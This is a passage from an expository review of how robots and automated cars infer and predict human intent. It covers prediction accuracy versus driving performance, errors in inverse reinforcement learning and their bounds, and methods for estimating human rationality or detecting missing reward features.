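The revised version also casts some doubt on the earlier task, stating that random predictions can be as useful as accurate ones if a robot starts behind a person and accelerates to move them out of the way. That is hard to reconcile with the off-policy network's failure to pass in the first version. At the least, the crossovers at 500 and 900 samples depend heavily on the manoeuvre, so a designer could not use them to decide how much data a real car needs.

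Each version covers one driving task and one intent model. Every driver is a program, and the alterations are the researchers' guesses about how real people might differ from the model. The revised version also has fewer training runs, with five for each amount of data instead of 30.

### Accurate predictions and useful predictions

Other researchers, using more realistic planners and predictors, have since found that a more accurate human model doesn't always improve a robot's performance. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested eight predictors with two planners in a traffic simulator where other road users react to the car, and scored the driving on safety, comfort and speed. A predictor's average error on fixed recordings did not correlate significantly with how well the car drove.

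The correlation became much stronger when Tran and colleagues measured the error while the car was driving with that predictor. A prediction affects what the car does, which affects what other road users do and so changes which prediction is correct. They attribute 70–77% of the mismatch between accuracy and driving performance to this effect, depending on the planner. The same problem trapped the merging robot, whose recordings contained only the reactions that its own plans had provoked.

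Slow predictors can also make a car drive worse. In real time, the more sophisticated of Tran and colleagues' planners scored 0.753 with a predictor that assumes everyone keeps moving at their current velocity, and 0.616 with HiVT, a neural network that is much more elaborate. When the planner had 30 times as long to compute, the scores were 0.761 and 0.753. A goal-based model that solves a planning problem for every prediction could have the same disadvantage.

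How much a good prediction helps also depends on the planner. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested predictors with two planners in 50 interactive traffic scenes. One planner used only the most probable forecast for each road user, and the other prepared contingency plans for several possible futures.

| Predictor | Driving score, single forecast | Driving score, contingency plans |
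|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of what others will do | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| MTR, a large neural network | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini, with 86% fewer parameters | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| AutoBot, a small neural network | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Simple extrapolation of current movement | 0.697 | 0.748 |

With the simpler planner, extrapolating each road user's movement worked as well as the best neural networks. Even with perfect predictions, the simpler planner scored lower than the better planner did with extrapolation. AutoBot's forecasts changed a lot from one moment to the next, which probably hurt the planner that relied on a single forecast. The other road users in these scenes replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the experiment leaves out the effect that Tran and colleagues found most important.

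Some evidence comes from real people, though they were walking rather than driving. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) put a neural predictor on a self-balancing robot that moved among people in a laboratory. The predictor remained accurate, but the robot was no safer or more efficient than when it assumed that everyone would keep their current velocity.

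Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, ran a larger study with 80 participants in Michigan and Toulouse. Pairs of people built towers from blocks in a space 3.5 m square while a robot travelled between the same tables. Each pair worked with five versions of the robot, which differed only in how it predicted people's movements. When prediction error was lower, the people and the team as a whole were less productive, and people moved more smoothly but didn't report less discomfort.

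Stratton and colleagues offer an explanation based on the error measure, which averages the distance between predicted and actual positions. Two forecasts with the same average error can lead to very different plans. If one underestimates a person's speed, for example, the robot may try to cross in front of them and end up blocking their path.

The same study found that people did less to avoid collisions with the robot than the robot did to avoid collisions with them. In Michigan, where the robot was smaller, people on average moved slightly towards a collision. This is relevant to the merging experiment, where the goal-based robot succeeded by assuming that the driver would make room. But people walking near a robot that moves at no more than 0.3 m/s risk far less than drivers do, so drivers may well be more cautious.

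More accurate predictions do sometimes lead to better plans. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that a learned predictor produced better plans than simple extrapolation. Predictions that took the car's own plan into account did better still, and came close to the results with perfect knowledge. But the paper evaluated plans mainly by displacement error and accuracy, which is a different test from letting a car drive among people who react to it.

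A robot needs accurate predictions most where a mistake would change the outcome. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argue that researchers should identify which aspects of human behaviour matter most to the success of each kind of interaction and concentrate on modelling those. In the merging task, the driver's reaction when the robot moves in matters most. A model could predict long stretches of uneventful driving correctly and still be wrong about that reaction. They give the example of a model in which the car ahead never brakes late or hard. It may look realistic most of the time, but an automated car that relies on it might not drive defensively enough.

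### A test on German motorways

No one appears to have replicated the driving comparison with real drivers. The closest test is by Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*. They rebuilt a reward-based driver model by Sadigh and colleagues and checked it against drone recordings of German motorways. Swamy and colleagues had also followed Sadigh and colleagues' approach.

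The model's reward had four features: keeping a preferred speed, staying in lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. Siebinga and colleagues fitted separate weights to each of 5,581 lane changes to the left. The fitting failed for 41% of them. This seems to have happened mostly because the recordings were most easily explained by a driver who liked departing from their preferred speed.

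They then placed each of the 3,279 successfully fitted models in the scene its weights came from and gave it the exact future paths of the surrounding cars. Every human driver had changed lanes safely, but only 40.2% of the models did. Another 26.7% collided with a car, 15.0% left the road and 18.1% stayed behind the car in front. The models that changed lanes safely came closer to a collision than the human drivers had.

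The model performed poorly even under favourable conditions, but the idea that drivers pursue goals may not be the cause. The model planned only a fifth of a second ahead, in which time a car at the average recorded speed travels about 6 m, and drivers look much further ahead than that. It also chose the best action every time, whereas the method that fitted its weights allowed for imperfect choices. Planning further ahead or using better features might have prevented many of the collisions.

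Siebinga and colleagues did not connect the model to a car's controller, so it is unclear how often its mistakes would have caused bad driving. They also did not fit a black-box model to the same lane changes.

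## What happens when the intent model is wrong

The driver model in the motorway test often chose unsafe actions. A wrong intent model can also do harm before the robot predicts or plans, when the robot uses it to infer what a person wants. The robot then attributes the person's behaviour to the wrong goal and applies that goal in every new situation.

### Four kinds of error

An intent model can be wrong in its assumptions about what the person believes, how well they plan, what they care about or which options they have.

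A robot can be wrong about what a person believes, for example if it assumes the person saw a laptop that they overlooked. People also misjudge how the world works. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes people who overestimate their control over random events or expect good outcomes too often. Sometimes the person knew more than the robot does. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) points out that recordings from settings such as healthcare may lack observations that the decision-maker had. A sensible action then looks like a mistake, and the inferred reward may be misleading. The paper's method looks for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal.

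The robot may also be wrong about how people plan. Chan and colleagues' list includes people who look only a few steps ahead, weigh losses more heavily than gains, or judge an experience by its most intense moment. People also get better with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several earlier methods for learning from imperfect people assume that a person's policy stays fixed.

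Missing reward features are a third source of error. The designer in the drink scene listed laptops but not rugs, so the robot cannot conclude that the person was avoiding a rug. Finally, the robot may be wrong about the available options, for instance if someone had blocked a route. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which assuming the wrong set of options was sometimes catastrophic for the inference.

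All four errors can arise from the same recordings. Suppose the laptop stands beside the short route and the person takes the short route twice. The robot again starts with equal odds on *w* = 0 and *w* = 1 and assumes β = 4. It becomes 98.2% sure that *w* = 0, meaning the person doesn't mind carrying drinks past laptops. The table shows what the robot should conclude from the two trips if one of its assumptions is wrong.

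| Wrong assumption about | What really happened | Justified probability that *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The person didn't notice the laptop | 50% |
| Planning | The person chooses less reliably, with β = 1 | 73.1% |
| Features | The person dislikes a rug on the long route as much as an extra metre of walking | 56.2% |
| Options | Someone had blocked the long route | 50% |

The robot's output does not reveal that its intent model is wrong. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, a wrong model still implies a well-defined reward, but that reward may differ from the person's.

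### A laptop the person never saw

To someone who hasn't noticed the laptop, the two routes differ only in length. They take the short one on 88.1% of trips, whether or not they would mind passing a laptop. Each trip is equally likely under *w* = 0 and *w* = 1, so the probability of *w* = 0 should stay at 50%. But the robot's model gives a person with *w* = 1 a low probability of taking the short route, so each short trip multiplies the odds of *w* = 0 by about 7.4, as in the earlier example.

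More data of the same kind makes the error worse. After five such trips the robot is 99.995% sure, although the correct probability is still 50%. If the person then notices the laptop and starts making the detour, the robot must see five detours to return to 50%. A robot that had known the first five trips were uninformative would be 88.1% sure of *w* = 1 after a single detour.

After the first two trips, the robot's average estimate of *w* is 0.018, so it will avoid a laptop only if the detour adds less than 1.8 cm. With the correct probability of 50%, it would accept detours of up to 50 cm. If the person's true penalty is 1 and avoiding a laptop in another room adds 20 cm, the robot loses 0.8 points on every trip by walking past it.

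A cloned policy trained on the same two trips would also carry the drink past the laptop in this room. It copies the person's action, whereas the goal-inferring robot mistakes the person's oversight for a preference and applies it everywhere. If the designer's feature covers all electronic devices, that robot will treat phones and televisions the same way. The cloned policy may also behave badly in other rooms, but not because of an inferred preference.

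If a robot only predicts what people will do, the mistake does little harm as long as the person keeps overlooking laptops. Once the person notices a laptop, the robot predicts a 13% chance of the detour, but someone with *w* = 1 would take it 88.1% of the time.

### Too much confidence in each choice

Now suppose the person did see the laptop both times, but chooses with β = 1. Someone this unreliable takes the short route on 62.2% of trips if *w* = 0 and on 37.8% if *w* = 1. Each trip should multiply the odds by only 1.65, so the probability after two trips should be 73.1%. A robot that assumes β = 4 reaches 98.2% from the same trips. It calculates a one in 56 chance of being wrong, when the real chance is more than one in four.

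This error tends to fade with more data. Someone with *w* = 1 and β = 1 takes the long route on 62.2% of trips, so long trips eventually outnumber short ones and even the overconfident robot settles on *w* = 1. But the robot can still be wrong if it acts too early, because such a person takes the short route on both of the first two trips 14% of the time.

If *w* can take any value, a different problem remains. A robot that assumes β = 4 and a fixed cost of 1 per metre infers *w* = 0.625 from a long-route rate of 62.2%, although the true value is 1. It would therefore refuse an 80 cm detour that the person would want. If the robot can also adjust the cost of distance, and sees enough different rooms to estimate it, it infers costs of 0.25 per metre and 0.25 per laptop. Both are a quarter of their true values, but passing a laptop is still as bad as walking one metre, so the robot chooses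 correctly.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that, for soft-optimal people, a wrong assumption about how randomly they act only rescales the learned reward. The paper adds that the expert's suboptimality, judged by the robot's assumptions, grows with the square of the mismatch, so it stays very small when the mismatch is small.

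### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from planning

A robot could try to learn both what the person wants and how they plan. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that no amount of observed behaviour makes this possible without further assumptions.

1. A person's policy results from a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes.
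2. The robot can observe only the policy. Suppose it already knows the policy perfectly, so that further observation would teach it nothing.
3. For every possible reward, there is some planner that produces exactly this policy. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always output the same policy.
4. The person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward at all. Whatever the robot does, under some reward its regret, meaning its shortfall from the best possible score, is at least half the largest regret possible.
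5. A preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest.
6. The robot therefore needs assumptions about the person's reward or planner that it cannot get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative.

Even when the intent model is right, more than one reward can explain a person's behaviour. Demonstrations from other environments can reduce that ambiguity, but they cannot resolve the further ambiguity about which planner the person uses, because for any reward there is a planner that accounts for the person's behaviour in every environment.

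Most of the work in the argument is in its fifth step. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Any such program contains enough information to produce the person's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

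- The person wants nothing, and their planner always outputs the observed policy.
- The person gets 1 point for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person loses 1 point for doing whatever they in fact do, and picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation produces another explanation that fits the same behaviour. In the drink scene, the reversed explanation describes a person who likes long walks and likes carrying drinks past laptops, but always picks the route they like least. In every possible room, this person behaves exactly like someone who dislikes both, and the program that describes them is only slightly longer than the sensible one.

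Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanations people would find reasonable are more complex than the absurd ones. They call these results about simplicity semi-formal because they measure simplicity by program length, which depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

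The argument matters much less for prediction. A robot that only needs to forecast a person's route can use either the original or its mirror image, since both predict the same route. One of the two researchers argues similarly in an online post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, that if two theories make the same predictions, no data will change their relative probability, and someone who only wants predictions can use either. A serving robot has to choose between the original and the mirror image, because it would avoid laptops under one and seek them out under the other.

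The person's beliefs are also unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its model of the world, including its beliefs about cause and effect. Behaviour only partly determines this model, so several different actions may remain possible when the environment changes. A robot therefore can't rely on past trips to tell whether the person knew about the laptop.

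### How much a designer has to assume

Designers always start with some assumptions, and modest ones may be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people judge one another irrational and often agree in these judgments, which implies that people share some normative assumptions. The infants who expected the circle to take the efficient route may have been using one of these assumptions.

One possible assumption is that a person is more likely to take the best action than any other. This rules out a person who wants nothing, and one who wants the opposite of what their actions suggest and acts against their own wants. It does not rule out a reward for doing whatever the person does, but that reward is harmless in familiar situations because it only makes the robot copy the person's most frequent choice.

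Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove which errors in the model of the person a robot with unlimited data can tolerate. The robot assumes one of three models. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the person applies the Boltzmann rule to the best achievable value of each action.

| Model the robot assumes | When the robot still finds the best policy | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
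|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Under no error | Never, even if the model is right |
| Soft-optimal | Under some errors that are hard to describe | If only the weight on varied choices is wrong |
| Boltzmann-rational | If the person's likeliest actions are the best ones | If only β is wrong |

A robot that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour can still infer a person's intent when it is wrong about how often they make mistakes and which ones, as long as the best actions are the most likely. This is a good reason to prefer that model to one in which people never make mistakes.

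The guarantee also requires that some reward the robot considers can reproduce the person's behaviour exactly, and a short list of features can prevent this. Suppose the laptop stands beside each route equally often, and a person with *w* = 1 takes the better route on 60% of trips in both arrangements. With β = 4 and a fixed cost of 1 per metre, no value of *w* gives 60% in both. The best fit is *w* ≈ 0.23, so the robot walks past the laptop when it stands beside the short route, although the person usually avoided it. If the robot can also adjust the cost of distance, it can reproduce both rates exactly with a cost of 0 per metre and 0.1 per laptop. It then takes the better route in both arrangements, but it does not prefer the short route in a room without laptops.

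The assumption that the best actions are the most likely accounts for random mistakes, but not for someone who consistently makes the same mistake. The person who overlooked the laptop usually took the worse route, and so does a driver who always looks too few steps ahead. Psychologists have documented many such systematic errors, so designers need more specific assumptions about at least some of them.

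### How small errors can become large ones

Skalse and Abate also proved in 2023 that none of the three models guarantees the correct optimal policy if the robot is wrong about the discount factor or the dynamics. The proof leaves open whether a small error in the discount factor causes only a small error in the reward. In 2024, they measured the error in the reward and found that it can be very large.

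One way to compare two rewards is by how they rank policies in a given environment. The distance between them is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Almost all pairs of unrelated rewards have a distance close to 0.5. If the learned reward is a small distance from the true one, a robot that optimises the learned reward is guaranteed not to do much worse under the true one, relative to the range of possible scores.

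Skalse and Abate show that a small error in the assumed behaviour can make a robot infer the wrong preferences. Suppose β = 4 and two people with *w* = 0.49 and *w* = 0.51 take the long route on 49% and 51% of trips, respectively. A slight error in the intent model is enough to confuse the two people, although they rank the routes in opposite ways. Here the mistake loses only a hundredth of a point, because both people are nearly indifferent. Skalse and Abate also show that excluding rewards close to zero doesn't help in general, since a reward can contain large amounts that cancel out over a whole trip and only a tiny part that affects the person's choices.

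A wrong discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose one route leads through a hallway, and two rewards differ only there. The second reward adds 95 points for entering the hallway and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later loss counts as 95 and the changes cancel. With a factor of 0.94, it counts as 94, so the hallway route gains one point, which is twice the difference between the two routes in the room without a laptop. A robot that assumes 0.95 can't distinguish the two rewards, but a person who discounts by 0.94 might choose differently under them. No matter how close the two discount factors are, this error produces a distance of about 0.5 for some rewards, as if the robot had learned something unrelated.

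The same holds if the robot is wrong about the dynamics. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward could give 1 point for any move to the right, while another could subtract 1 point for going straight right and add 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. With matching values for leftward moves, the person heads right under both rewards. A robot that thinks the floor isn't slippery will conclude that the person likes going straight right, but under the second reward they dislike it.

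Skalse and Abate call their results a serious challenge to using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what people want. They are less concerned about imitation, where the learned reward doesn't have to be the person's own. The proofs show that damaging rewards exist, but not how common they are. Few people would value entering a hallway at 95 points and leaving it at −100, and a designer who writes down a short list of plausible features excludes most such rewards. But the listed features must still be able to express the person's true reward, and every omission risks the missing-feature error.

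### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a negative and a positive result. The negative result is that a robot can infer a badly wrong reward even when a person behaves almost exactly as the robot assumes in every situation and under every reward. The proof uses a hypothetical person who departs from the robot's model only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions.

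Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The robot sees the person choose 1 once and infers that they prefer high numbers. In fact, the person prefers low numbers, except for a very strong preference for numbers extremely close to 1. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the person's unusual preference has to match the recorded choices exactly.

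For the positive result, they assume that a single reward fits the recordings best and that the probabilities of actions respond to the reward in a regular way. As one weight increases, for instance, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. Then

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and those the robot would expect under the true reward, averaged over the situations the person visits. The constant *c* is large if small changes in the weights would visibly change the person's behaviour.

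The drink scene satisfies these conditions if the robot considers only values of *w* between 0 and 1. Suppose a person with *w* = 1 overlooks the laptop on 10% of trips. A robot that assumes they always see it will, with enough data, estimate *w* at 0.85. The squared error is 0.021, below the bound of 0.028. The estimate falls to 0.5 if the person overlooks the laptop half the time, and to 0 if they always overlook it. The error grows gradually as the robot's model of the person gets worse, and becomes large only when that model is badly wrong.

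If the robot considers values of *w* up to 2, *c* falls from 1.68 to 0.04 and the bound becomes about forty times weaker. Someone with *w* = 2 makes the detour on 99.8% of trips, so their behaviour reveals little about the exact value of *w*, and a slight error in the model can shift the estimate a lot.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two specific biases, false beliefs about the dynamics and a discount factor that is too low. In both cases the bound is proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants can be very large. For false beliefs about the dynamics, the constant is twice the number of actions times the largest reward, divided by (1 − γ)². With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, the values in their gridworlds, the constant is 75,000. A bound this loose guarantees little, so the experiments are more informative.

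In three gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 points or stop at a nearer place worth 1, with a 30% chance of slipping at each step. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping and others overvalued the near future, while the robot assumed they were noisily optimal. In the game Lunar Lander, the robot had to infer the landing pad's location from the actions of pilots who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. In every test, the error in the inferred reward rose with the error in the human model, but no faster than in proportion.

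Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. These players tended not to compensate enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers cloned a policy from the pooled recordings, treated it as the true human, and gave the robot a series of models that mixed this clone with a near-optimal pilot. The more of the clone a model contained, the more accurately the robot located the pad. This is encouraging, but the models improved because they contained more of the same policy that stood in for the true human. A designer who adds one psychological bias at a time may not see such steady improvement. Each experiment also involved only one unknown number.

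Skalse and Abate object to comparing weights, because two rewards with nearly equal weights can rank policies in opposite ways, as they do for the two people with *w* = 0.49 and 0.51. They also object that real recordings usually fit more than one reward, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when their regularity condition holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the first two limitations and give a small navigation problem in which the condition fails. In that problem, going up is the best choice if the unknown reward is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

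The two groups' theorems are compatible. Skalse and Abate (2024) show that, for most models, there is at least one reward for which a small error would mislead the robot. Hong and colleagues exclude the most troublesome cases by assumption and then bound the average error. A designer can get closer to meeting Hong and colleagues' conditions by using few features and recording the person in varied situations, which makes it more likely that only one reward fits the recorded behaviour.

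### What irrational behaviour reveals

A robot can learn more from a person who sometimes makes mistakes than from a perfectly rational one. In the drink scene, someone who always takes the better route behaves the same with *w* = 0.6 as with *w* = 5, so the robot learns only that *w* exceeds 0.5. With β = 4, a person with *w* = 0.6 makes the detour on 60% of trips and a person with *w* = 5 on practically all of them. If the robot knows β, it can infer how strong the preference is from how often the person makes mistakes.

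Chan and colleagues tested this idea with simulated people, each with one of eight biases. In 20 small random environments, the robot knew exactly which bias the person had and had to identify the person's reward from 64 possibilities. With 30 recorded actions, the robot inferred the reward better from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one for seven of the eight biases, at least at some strength. The exception was the bias that distorts how people perceive gains and losses.

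The same effect appeared in a driving simulator, where the robot had to tell apart four rewards that differed in how much the driver valued speed. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the robot gives the true reward, so lower is better. Guessing evenly among the four rewards gives 1.386.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

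Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars regardless of what they valued, so the robot learned almost nothing about their values. Drivers who planned fewer steps ahead left the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, and merged otherwise.

These benefits depend on the robot knowing the bias. When the robot assumed that biased people were Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were often worse than if it had ignored the data and kept its prior. The overlooked laptop shows how this can happen. Before the two trips, the robot gives each value of *w* a probability of 50%, so its log loss is 0.69. Afterwards, its log loss is 0.02 if *w* = 0 but 4.02 if *w* = 1. Both values are still equally likely because the trips contain no information about *w*, so the average log loss has risen to 2.02.

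Approximate knowledge of the bias was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rational behaviour. A robot that knew the person was short-sighted also did better, even if it modelled the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a steep discount instead of a fixed number of steps. But Chan and colleagues say that a robot still needs a precise model to learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

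Chan and colleagues' warning about Boltzmann-rational models seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' optimism, though Dragan is an author of both papers. Part of the difference is in how they score the robot. Hong and colleagues measure how far a single best estimate is from the truth, so the robot's confidence doesn't affect its score. Chan and colleagues use log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. When the person has β = 1, a robot that assumes β = 4 may eventually settle on the right value, but it is far too confident after two trips. A robot that watches for weeks before acting can tolerate this kind of error better than one that starts serving drinks on the first day.

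Chan and colleagues used only simulated people, partly because researchers cannot observe a real person's reward. To check an inferred reward, they would need to learn the true one from what the person does or says, which requires another assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem in their test with real players because the game determined where players were supposed to land, but there is no comparable standard for how much a person minds carrying a drink past a laptop.

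## Detecting and correcting a wrong intent model

When a person repeatedly does things a robot considered unlikely, the robot has evidence that its intent model is wrong. It can respond by trusting the model less, estimating a particular bias, learning from data how the person plans, or adding a learned correction to its goal-based predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone does not separate what people want from how they plan, so each remedy needs some assumption that cannot come from observation.

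### Estimating β while watching

In the examples so far, the designer chose β in advance. The robot can instead treat β as unknown and update the probability of each possible value after every action.

Suppose laptops are missing from the robot's list of features, so it assumes that a person wants only the shortest route. It initially assigns equal probability to β = 4 and β = 0. The person then takes the long route three times. On each trip, the probability of that choice is 11.9% if β = 4 and 50% if β = 0.

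| Long trips seen | Probability that β = 0 | Predicted chance that the next trip is long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 31.0% |
| 1 | 80.7% | 42.7% |
| 2 | 94.6% | 48.0% |
| 3 | 98.7% | 49.5% |

A robot that kept β at 4 would still give the long route a probability of only 11.9%, and might plan to drive along it. The robot that estimates β keeps clear of both routes. But the probability it gives the long route never rises above 50%, even if the person takes that route every day for a year, and its model still treats a short walk as the person's only goal.

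Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed this idea for a small quadcopter flying in a room where a person is walking. They call β "model confidence", because a low value may only mean that the robot doesn't know about something the person is responding to. At each moment, the robot

1. updates the probabilities of about ten values of β, according to how well each explains the person's latest movement;
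2. forecasts where the person could be at each future moment, which covers a wider area if β is probably low;
3. rejects any planned position with more than a 1% chance of a collision, allowing for the worst error the quadcopter could make in following its plan.

The robot also has to regain confidence when the person becomes predictable again. In the drink scene, it would take eight short trips after the three long ones to make β = 4 the more likely value. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues let the probabilities drift back towards equality, so that old evidence counts for less. If the probabilities drifted a tenth of the way before each trip, four short trips would be enough.

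The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. They compared the robot that estimated β with one that always had high confidence (β = 10) and one that always had low confidence (β = 0.05). When people walked straight to a goal the robots knew about, all three did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill the robots didn't know about, the robot that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer. It also reached its destination sooner. When people walked to an unknown goal, the three robots were about equally safe, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster.

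The walks were recordings, so the people in them could not react to the quadcopter. The 1% limit also applies to each moment separately, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. If the chance of a collision is 1% at each of ten moments, the chance over the whole flight could be as high as 10%. Frequent replanning reduces this risk because the robot can change course when a person starts to behave unexpectedly.

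Speed matters for the same reason, and researchers are still trying to improve it. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration for the Bayesian calculation.

### Noticing that a feature is missing

A robot learning a task can estimate β together with the reward. If none of the rewards it considers explains the person's actions well, β will be low for all of them, which suggests that the person cares about something the designer left out.

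Suppose the robot in the drink scene has laptops on its list and gives equal prior probability to the four combinations of *w* = 0 or 1 and β = 4 or 0. After three long trips, the probability of *w* = 1 and β = 4 rises from 25% to 73.1%, and the probability of β = 0 falls from 50% to 26.7%. The robot's confidence increases after the same trips that sharply reduced it when laptops were missing from its list.

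Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, tested this on a robot arm with seven joints. Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The researchers fixed the overall size of the weights, because doubling every weight and halving β would leave the predicted behaviour unchanged.

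| What people tried to do | What the robot concluded |
|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right goal |
| Keep the cup away from their own body, which was not on the list | Low confidence in every goal |
| The same, from another starting position | High confidence in the wrong goal, avoiding the laptop, after some demonstrations |
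| Keep the cup close to the table | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right goal from all 12 together |

The third result shows how detection can fail. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so a feature on the list could explain them. A person avoiding a rug next to the laptop would mislead the robot in the same way. Other people in the test moved close to the laptop, and their demonstrations correctly left the robot uncertain. More varied demonstrations therefore make it harder for a wrong goal to explain them all.

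The last result is a false alarm. The designers had defined closeness to the table as the sum of distances along the whole path, so the ideal movement was to lower the cup to table height immediately. People lowered it gradually, and the robot treated this as a mistake even though the right feature was on its list.

A robot that finds β low for every goal can stop and ask the person what they want, or ignore the demonstration and keep its earlier beliefs. Bobu and colleagues tested the second response with physical corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is working. To make the calculation fast enough, the robot estimated β from how much effort the push seemed to waste:

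β = *k* / (2λ(|*u*|² − |*u**|²))

Here *u* is the actual push, *u** is the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, *k* is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much the person dislikes effort. Suppose a push has strength 5. If 4.9 would have been enough, the squares differ by about 1. If 3 would have been enough, they differ by 16, and β is about 16 times lower. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to bring a cup closer to the table. Twisting the gripper to set the cup upright may also lower it a little, but wastes effort if the aim was to lower it.

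The robot then adjusts its weights only as far as it believes that its features explain the push:

change in weights ∝ probability that the push is explained × change in feature totals

The robot learned how β relates to this probability from pushes by 12 people who were not in the main study and whose instructions the researchers knew. In the main study, 12 participants corrected the arm on four tasks, two of which involved a feature missing from the robot's list. On those two tasks, the robot that estimated β ended closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push (*p* = 0.001), though it still had no way to learn the missing feature. There was no significant difference on the other two tasks. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β, but they did not rate it significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding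 what they wanted.

Bobu and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people choose. If the person in the drink scene takes the long route out of habit, β falls just as it does when laptops are missing from the list. The method also becomes less useful as the list of features grows, because a longer list can explain more behaviour. If the reward can take any form, some reward, such as log π, always explains the behaviour perfectly, so β never falls.

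### Estimating a particular bias

If designers know roughly how people's decisions are biased, they can build that bias into the intent model and estimate its strength. Banerjee and colleagues did this for limited attention in October 2025, in a method called attention-aware inverse planning. A driver can't attend to everything on the road, so the method assumes that the driver picks some objects and plans as if the others didn't exist.

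The model gives each set of objects *C* a value:

value of *C* = actual score of the plan made with *C* − number of objects in *C*

The probability that the person attends to *C* is then proportional to exp(value of *C* + bias). The bias adds a weight λ for every object of a given type, and is positive for objects that tend to catch the person's attention. To estimate λ, the robot works out how well each possible *C* would explain the person's actions, then finds the λ that makes those actions most probable.

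In the drink scene, suppose *w* = 1 and the laptop stands beside the short route. Someone who notices the laptop takes the long route, which scores −1.5, and loses another 1 for the attention, for a total of −2.5. Someone who ignores it takes the short route and actually scores −2. Without any bias, the person therefore notices the laptop on 37.8% of trips. If they take the long route on 60% of trips, the robot infers a bias of λ ≈ 0.9 towards noticing laptops.

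This works only because the robot already knows that *w* = 1. With *w* = 2, ignoring the laptop would reduce the person's reward more, and the same 60% would imply λ ≈ −0.1, a slight tendency to overlook laptops. The robot can't estimate both *w* and λ from one arrangement of the room. Banerjee and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the reward is known, and leave joint inference to later work.

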